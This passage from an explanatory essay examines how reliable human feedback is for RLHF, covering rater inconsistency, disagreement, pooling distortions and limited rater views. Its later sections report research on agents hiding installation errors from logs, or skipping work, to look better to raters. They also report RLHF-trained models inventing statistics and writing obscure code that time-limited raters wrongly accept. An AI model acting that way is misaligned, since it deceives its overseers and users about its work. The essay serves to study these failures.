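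Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph they had rejected. They noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu's participants could defend a choice they hadn't made just as fluently. One had picked a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

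Participants made their original choices before the swap, with both answers in front of them. On the next page they saw only one answer and had no particular reason to suspect a trick. A participant could have chosen for a good reason and then trusted the page to show the answer they had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of the original choices meant nothing. Ordinary rating platforms don't swap answers, so they store the original click as the label.

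The explanations suggest that many of the original choices had reasons behind them. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant didn't report a swap but described the answer they had first selected. One person praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original answer. In another 42 cases the explanation fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu suggests that people should check a sample.

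A missed swap is better evidence about explanations than about choices. Wu found that explanations written after a missed swap were similar in length and timing to ordinary ones, so a developer who asked raters for reasons to improve ratings couldn't use either measure to pick them out. Earlier experiments found that the effect can last. People who accepted a swapped face tended to prefer that face later, and people who accepted reversed political answers shifted their voting intentions. We would expect this if some preferences are constructed. But researchers would have to show people the same pairs again to learn whether the original choices were stable, which Wu leaves for future work.

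### How much error a reward model can absorb

Unstable ratings matter less if a reward model can learn the right preferences despite them. Wu tested this by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons collected by Anthropic, after reversing some of the labels. Wu mainly measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, on test pairs with unaltered labels. Reversing 16.3% of the training labels halved the margin for a small model, DeBERTa. For Gemma-2-2B, which has about 23 times as many parameters, halving the margin required reversing 32.6%.

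Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by only 4.5.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of the difference. If raters choose answer A with probability p, and someone reverses a random share s of the labels, A wins in the data with probability

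p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If raters choose A over B 95 times in 100, the reward gap is about 2.9. After 20% of the labels are reversed, the labels favor A 77 times in 100 and the gap falls by more than half, to 1.2. A still has the higher score, so the pair still counts as correct. This remains true until half the labels are reversed and the gap reaches zero.

A smaller margin does little harm on its own, because a developer could multiply all the rewards by two. More worryingly, reversing 10% of the labels changed the order of about 11% of the test pairs. This barely affected accuracy because the clean model was right only about two-thirds of the time, and nearly as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

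Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on random choice, and with half the labels reversed they were no better than random. Each damaged model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving. A reward model trained on the unreversed labels judged the picks, so the result shows how far the damaged models departed from that model, and people might have judged the picks differently.

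Mislabeling close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while mislabeling clear pairs left it largely intact. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, once on the pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) and once on those with the smallest (the close pairs). DeBERTa ordered 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model after errors on clear pairs, and 40% differently after errors on close pairs. One plausible reason is that many clear pairs teach the same distinctions. Thousands of comparisons can teach a model that a relevant answer beats a rude one, and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Fine distinctions appear mainly in the close pairs, so when those labels are wrong, there are few correct examples to offset them. Wu doesn't explain how the experiment measured closeness, which makes this hard to check.

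This result matters because raters were also least consistent on close pairs in the three-day retest. But Wu's test was harsher than real rating conditions, because it reversed every label on the close pairs and so taught the model the opposite of what raters preferred. In the retest, agreement on slight preferences was 59%, which corresponds to raters going against their own leaning about 29% of the time. These labels are therefore weak evidence of what raters prefer, but most of them still match the rater's leaning.

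Across all pairs, the retest implied an error rate of about 20%, which is between the rates that halved the margin for Wu's two models. The comparison is loose because HH-RLHF already contained errors before Wu added any. Still, it suggests that raters' ordinary inconsistency is enough to noticeably weaken a small reward model, and that the usual accuracy check would show little sign of the problem.

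### When standards rise

A rater's standard can also shift over months. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that didn't change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points in total. Over the same months, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, with a margin of error of about two points in either direction on the total change. That share did fall in the first months of the sample, which began in May 2023, but those votes covered only a small set of early models.

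Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. A voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. Say that A is worth 6 and B is worth 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks A, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The gap between the answers is 2 in each case, so a voter who had to choose would still choose A.

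Harder prompts don't fully explain the rise, which was 1.30 points a month even for easy, single-turn prompts in English. An influx of fussier people doesn't fully explain it either, because the rise was 1.90 points among voters the researchers could track for at least a month. New voters also had higher standards on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had on theirs. The data are limited because the researchers identified voters by internet address and had no text of the prompts or answers. They also can't tell whether people raised their thresholds or got better at spotting flaws.

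This doesn't necessarily count against premise 1, that raters would give the same verdict if they had the same information. A person who has spent a year with better systems knows more about what an AI model can do, so they may reasonably reject an answer that once impressed them, much as Dana changed her view of the email when she heard about Tom's first slide. A flat ranking also doesn't prove that individual voters' preferences were stable, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the total.

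The drift affects absolute ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which judge an answer on its own, differently from relative ratings, which compare it with another. An assistant's approval rate could fall over a year even if the assistant hadn't changed. Absolute ratings can also hide real progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end.

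Comparisons are safer to pool across months because a rise in the threshold doesn't change the difference between two answers. This is a good reason to train on them, but they can't show whether either answer is good enough, which is often what a company most wants to know. Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable.

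They also found a way to correct the absolute verdicts. Seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with enough votes seemed to get worse, and the average decline for all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. The researchers estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. A developer can make the same correction by keeping a few old models in its tests.

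The correction is useful for finding out whether a system has changed, but less so for measuring whether people are satisfied with it, because users expected more in 2024 than in 2023. A developer who wants to give users what they want now should leave the harsher judgments uncorrected.

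## Why raters disagree and what is lost when their verdicts are combined

Premise 2 concerns differences between people. Developers usually pool many raters' ratings into one reward model, so they need a way to combine conflicting verdicts without losing anything important. How much they risk losing depends on how often raters disagree and why.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It makes raters look better than they are, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

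κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers, agree on 63 of them, and each pick answer A half the time. If they chose independently, they would both pick A on about 25 pairs and both pick B on about 25, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.26, which means their agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

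Kappa also depends on how often raters use each category. If two raters each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. Randolph's kappa, a variant that sets chance agreement at 50% for two categories, is 0.80 for the same ratings. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to grade AI answers to clinical questions, reports Randolph's kappa. It also merges "agree" with "partially agree" because the finer categories added variability without adding value. Both choices are defensible, but they make kappas hard to compare across studies.

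Agreement in preference data tends to be low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used individual ratings from two 2024 datasets. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference. Both datasets separate slight preferences from strong ones, so the paper measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

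Experts sometimes agree far more than this. In *RouterWorld* (2026), six experts judged 150 items, most of which had a definite right answer. Pairs of experts agreed 95% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.89. Agreement can also be high on writing, as in *RAVEL* (2026), where pairs of writing experts scored AI-written texts and reached a kappa of 0.71.

But even experts can agree closely on one question and very little on another. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts judge 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the person, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement, though with so few replies the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared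 rubric to rate 360 AI responses on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of responses with diverging preferences, where raters picked different winners and at least one felt strongly. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, so a developer who downloaded it would see more consensus than the raters showed.

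The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
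| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Some of these disagreements occur because raters make mistakes. One HelpSteer2 user asked how to find a generator, a certain kind of number, and an answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes. A rater who knows number theory would mark this down, but others might miss the error. Better raters, more time and tools for checking facts all help prevent such mistakes.

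Ambiguous requests cause a different problem. One user asked the assistant to pretend to be the database program PostgreSQL, running as a server. One answer described itself in the first person as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt. Even skilled raters can't tell which the user wanted, but the user could say, and an assistant can ask. But when Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to ambiguous requests, clarifying questions averaged 6.94 out of 10, while answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48.

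Many of the remaining disagreements are about taste. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Raters who prefer different answers may each be accurately reporting what they like. Hiring better raters wouldn't end such disagreements, and there is no reason to want them to end.

Disagreements over values can look like disagreements over taste, but their consequences may be greater. For example, when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. The psychiatrists' disagreements also seem to be about values. Their scores differed systematically, and interviews showed that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy. Stricter instructions might have made them agree, but only by imposing one of those philosophies on all three. The study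 shows that trained people can disagree in this way, but three raters are too few to show how often they do.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreements come mostly from individual preferences and less from annotator error. Their evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers could find a plausible reason for a disagreement that wasn't the raters' actual reason, and when three of them independently assigned causes to the same examples, their kappa was just under 0.6. Many of the disagreements could also come from ordinary inconsistency. If four raters all leaned towards the same answer but each chose it only 80% of the time, as the three-day retest suggested, they would disagree on 59% of pairs.

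Strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues found them in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. On some pairs, the verdicts were spread almost evenly over every option, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. If everyone had been indifferent, the verdicts should have clustered in the middle.

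### What one reward model learns from many raters

A reward model usually has no information about who rated an answer or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, including the rater's identity, their mood, and the standard they had in mind. The reward model has to give each answer one number, so it averages over the hidden context in some way.

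Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on raters' combined comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a method for counting votes. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against all the alternatives when every pair is equally common. With the Bradley–Terry formula, fitting ends when each answer's predicted average win rate matches its average win rate in the data. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so the answers with the highest rewards are the ones that win most often. The proof assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to give any answer any reward.

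Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C in 60% of comparisons each, so its Borda count is 60%. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, so its Borda count is 70%. The reward model therefore prefers B, although A would win a direct vote against either B or C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of collective decision-making in machine learning, lists this among the known weaknesses of standard RLHF.

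B isn't a bad choice, since nobody ranks it last. The bigger problem is that B wins only because C was on the list. If the same raters compared only A and B, A would get the higher reward, so the developer's choice of which answers to show can determine which one wins. Raters could also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop to 40% and A would win.

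Pooling works well under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. This assumption is reasonable when raters differ only through random error, but it fails when one answer divides people much more than the others do.

Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that leave the grant out. Most users have one less paragraph to read, but poorer students miss information they may need to pay for college.

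Hidden context also has measurable effects in real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged about half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them gets no information about which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness half did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, which could happen even if no rater made a mistake.

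Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model favours one answer even when raters disagree about which is better, although it could give both nearly equal rewards. They trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between its rewards for the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 where most raters called a tie. A system trained on these rewards would learn to favour one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it favours an answer that everybody likes.

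Jiang and colleagues report that the scores of reward models and AI judges correlated less strongly with people's average ratings on answers people disagreed about, and on answers of similar quality. Part of this drop is probably statistical. Correlations shrink when researchers compare only answers with similar ratings, because there is less variation to predict, and the average of 25 ratings is less precise when those ratings are far apart.

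### When the minority cares more

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose that 60% of raters value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, even though its mean value (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36) is about half that of B (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70).

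*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies this loss using a ratio, the highest mean value that any policy could achieve divided by the mean value that a given method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. In the example above, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9.

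Real raters are less consistent than those in the example, which helps pooling favour the better answer. Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which β sets how reliably they pick the answer they value more. They illustrate their results with a β of about 4.6, at which a person picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. The 60% who barely prefer A would then choose it only 61% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer B would choose it 99% of the time. A would win 37% of comparisons overall, so pooling would correctly favour B. A would win most comparisons only if β were above about 16. People who don't care much choose almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out and those who care more decide the result.

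This doesn't always identify the better answer. Suppose that 19% of raters value answer A at 1 and all the other answers at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When β is 4.6, A wins about half its comparisons with every rival, and the rivals split evenly among themselves, so every pair looks tied. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can identify A from the data, even though its mean value is 0.19 and each rival's is 0.08.

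Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that, with one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

once there are many possible answers. This comes to 2.34 when β is 4.6. One existing method achieves it. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee, which is the square of this number, or about 5.5.

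RLHF's distortion can be much worse when training penalizes the model for straying from the starting model. In one construction, raters almost always compare answers A and B with a popular third answer, C, and rarely with each other. The reward model fits the common comparisons at the expense of the rare ones, and ranks B above A even though A's mean value is far higher. The starting model hardly ever produces C, so the penalty keeps the trained model away from C, and it settles on B. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with β.

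These results are worst-case proofs, so they don't show how much a typical assistant loses. They also leave open a case close to common practice, in which raters compare answers from the starting model itself. The bounds apply outside training too. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same formula, so its top model could in theory be less useful to the average visitor than a model ranked below it.

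### Whether one person's values can be compared with another's

All these averages add up numbers from different people. Economists have long objected that nothing ensures those numbers are in the same units. A person's choices can show that they prefer A to B, and perhaps that this preference is stronger than their preference for B over C, but not that it is stronger than someone else's.

The 60–40 case supports the objection. If the majority's values were ten times as large, they would value A at 6 and B at 5. People who always pick what they prefer would still make the same choices, but the mean value would now be 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B. A would become the better answer without any change in the evidence.

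Gölz and colleagues deal with this by assuming that everyone's values lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same β. Under the second assumption, a person who chooses more consistently counts as caring more. A hurried rater with strong feelings could therefore count for less than a careful one with mild preferences.

One reply is that any way of pooling verdicts compares people's stakes. A developer who counts each verdict once treats a slight preference and a serious need as equally important. This is hard to defend in the Pell Grant case, where one student wants a shorter answer and another needs to know how to pay for college. People make rough comparisons of stakes all the time, and these are often good enough. In the 60–40 case, the original figure for the majority's stakes would have to be nearly seven times too low for A to be the better answer.

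The reply is convincing when the stakes are very unequal. It doesn't help much with close cases, and a developer who acts on it gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What the proposed remedies have achieved

The mildest remedy is to train reward models that predict disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when the ratings conflict. A developer can then train cautiously by using the low end of each answer's range as its score. On the mixed HH-RLHF data, their best cautious model scored the harmful response higher on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. Without the caution, the same model did worse than the standard one, at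 32.1%. The cautious model's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer was slightly lower than the standard model's, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

Zhang and colleagues built a version that also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. They tested how often it could tell a pair of answers that strongly divided raters from a pair on which raters agreed. It was right 62% of the time on MultiPref, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The standard reward model, which was equally good at predicting which answer a rater would choose, was right 46% of the time. A related model reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These models can flag some disputes for a person to look at, but they miss too many for a developer to rely on them alone.

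Flagging disputes can improve evaluations too. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. In 21 of the 50, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and each time the judge favored the answer that complied. A developer who saw only the total score would not know that it rewarded one side of a dispute. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability.

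Another way to report disagreement is to let raters accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each AI answer they saw as acceptable or not. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. The paper's introductory example asks when Malaysia became independent. One acceptable answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted.

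Random acceptance would explain the 79% figure as well as distinct cultural viewpoints would. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would hide, but we can't tell why from the 79%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. Some accepted a less popular answer because it explained a local tension, such as the one between Malay as the national language and the language habits of private companies. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis and don't test a remedy.

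Some more ambitious remedies sort raters into clusters and train the system to do as well as possible for the worst-off cluster. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, go further and give different users different mixes of answers. They keep one mix for each group, such as an age band or a level of expertise, and blend the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. They proved that, with enough data, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues showed was possible for a whole population. Small groups need more comparisons, because a group's error shrinks as more of its members rate answers.

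They tested the group-aware method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using each person's ratings to simulate a single comparison for training. For the worst-served group in each run, the best fixed mix would have been, on average, 8% better than what the group-aware method served, 28% better than what Nash learning served, and 12% better than coffees chosen at random. Nash learning serves everyone the same mix. Since random choice did much better than Nash learning, much of the group-aware method's advantage came from avoiding the harm that a single optimised mix did to some groups. In a similar test on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the gaps were 7% for the group-aware method, 36% for Nash learning and 74% for random choice. An AI model role-playing various people supplied those ratings, so this is weak evidence about human readers. Neither test involved training a language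 model.

Group-aware methods also require knowing which groups a user belongs to, and the groups have to match what people disagree about. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee approaches zero loss when a group's members all share a favourite answer, but knowing the group doesn't help if they disagree as much as the general population does. Giving users different answers suits disputes over length or technical difficulty, where one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. It is a poor way to settle whether an assistant should suggest methods of physically disciplining a pet, because the animal bears the consequences whichever answer its owner prefers.

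## Persuasive but wrong answers

Raters who all agree can still be wrong, so the argument also needs premise 3, that raters can see what makes an output good or bad. That premise fails when the error is outside the rater's view, as it was with the robot hand, or when the error is visible but the rater lacks the time or knowledge to find it. In both cases the rater may accept a wrong output as right, which makes the error persuasive.

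### Tone and length

Checking an answer is slow, so raters often rely on quick signs of quality, such as length or a confident tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite early evidence of this from two 2023 studies. They cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, for the finding that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. For a similar finding about wordy answers, they cite a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another.

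A mild bias towards confidence can lead a reward model to prefer wrong answers when few raters can check the facts. Suppose that raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one. Raters who can check the facts pick the correct answer 90% of the time. The others judge by tone, and pick the confident answer 60% of the time. If half of the raters can check, the correct answer wins 65% of comparisons, and a reward model will rank it higher. If only one in ten can check, it wins 45%, and the reward model will rank the wrong answer higher. The ranking flips when the share of raters who can check falls below one in five.

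A preference for long answers is a bias only when extra length raises the rating of an answer that serves the reader no better. Length and level of detail were the most common cause of disagreement in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues studied, and many of those raters probably wanted different things.

Developers have a decent chance of noticing when training for human approval makes a model's answers obviously worse. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a language model against a reward model built from upvotes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The language model's answers got longer and worse, and anyone who reads a few of them can tell that something has gone wrong. A confident mistake is harder to catch by reading the answers, because the developer may believe it too.

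### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can't detect some errors from what they are shown. For example, when a chatbot searches the web, users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the pages it drew on. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened.

They assume that the rater fills the gap with a belief. After seeing a record o, such as a log file, the rater gives a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that could have produced it. The rater then judges the record by the average value of those possibilities:

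apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the actual value of the course of events s to the rater, and the sum is over all possible courses of events. The other assumptions favour RLHF. A single rater with fixed aims follows the Bradley–Terry formula and supplies as many comparisons as the developer wants. Under these assumptions, training produces the behaviour with the highest average apparent value.

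In their first example, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 to the user. It can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 to that value, and failure subtracts 5. Suppose the installation works half the time. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than a visible one.

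When the log says nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Suppose the rater thinks these equally likely. The first outcome is worth 1 and the second is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the silent log looks worth −2. A log with a visible error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look 2 points better, although it is really 1 point worse. Averaging over successes and failures gives these totals:

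| What the agent does | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Stops after the drivers | −2.0 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors unless raters are more than 83% sure that a log with no error messages conceals a failure. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they had witnessed, which would push that suspicion towards zero.

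Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, where the agent earns more approval by making the rater overestimate it more. The definition concerns the rater's beliefs, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

Suspicious raters create a different problem. In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and should now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth -1, and we again assume that the installation works half the time. By default, the installer writes to the log only when something goes wrong, so an empty log could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the user doesn't want, reducing the value of the outcome by, say, 1.

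If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, they value a silent log at 0.5. Installing NumPy quietly has a true value of 2, but the rater values it at −0.25 because they give almost no credit for the successes and see all the failures. Installing it with detailed logging has a true value of 1.5, which the rater judges correctly. Training therefore selects detailed logging, and the user gets a worse result than a quiet installation would have given. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

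In the second example, no level of trust makes the quiet installation the agent's best option, because doing nothing produces the same silent log more reliably. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5, so the agent does best by skipping NumPy and getting the credit without risking a visible failure.

The general result follows from a short piece of bookkeeping. For any behaviour,

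average apparent value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the one that is truly best, switching from the truly best to the best-looking raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The apparent value minus the true value therefore increases. Since this difference equals the rater's overestimation minus their underestimation, the rater must overestimate the agent more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. In overjustification, the agent informs the rater better but serves the user worse. The proof requires that the same events always produce the same record. It doesn't show how often the two behaviours differ in practice or how much worse off the user is.

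A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their examples with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. It failed in a version of the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. How the rater valued that difference therefore could not be inferred from comparisons of logs. Real raters' beliefs would be much harder to determine, and they vary from person to person.

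A simpler remedy, where possible, is to show raters what they are missing, as OpenAI's researchers did when they added lines to the robot scene. A developer could also combine a few expensive ratings by people who see everything with a larger number of cheap ones.

### Whether training makes mistakes more convincing

The imaginary rater in these examples reasons sensibly about what is missing from the log. Real raters can also have all the evidence but run out of time to check it. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for time-limited raters to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks with gold labels, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which.

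The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. At 250 words a minute, they could have read about a fifth of it. The answer counted as correct came from three to five readers with no time limit.

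The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that come with the problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, people earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues used a different source of reward in each of three setups. In the two reading setups, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Because there were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the third setup, the researchers looked at how students checked programs in a pilot study. The students typically tried two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.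 This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with students' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different students' verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
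| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. People accepted wrong outputs more often after training, by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. The paper's summary writes these as percentages, but the increases relative to the starting rates are between 50% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first reading setup, people's overall error rate went from 43% to 59%, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

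The raters seem to have checked the trained model's outputs as carefully as the original model's. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other, or offer irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

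The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer of the small named functions that help a reader follow the logic. Raters relied on running test cases instead, and wrong programs often passed every case they tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58%. The rater accepted the trained model's program and rejected the untrained model's because its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

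Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels. Correctness improved, and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the reading results

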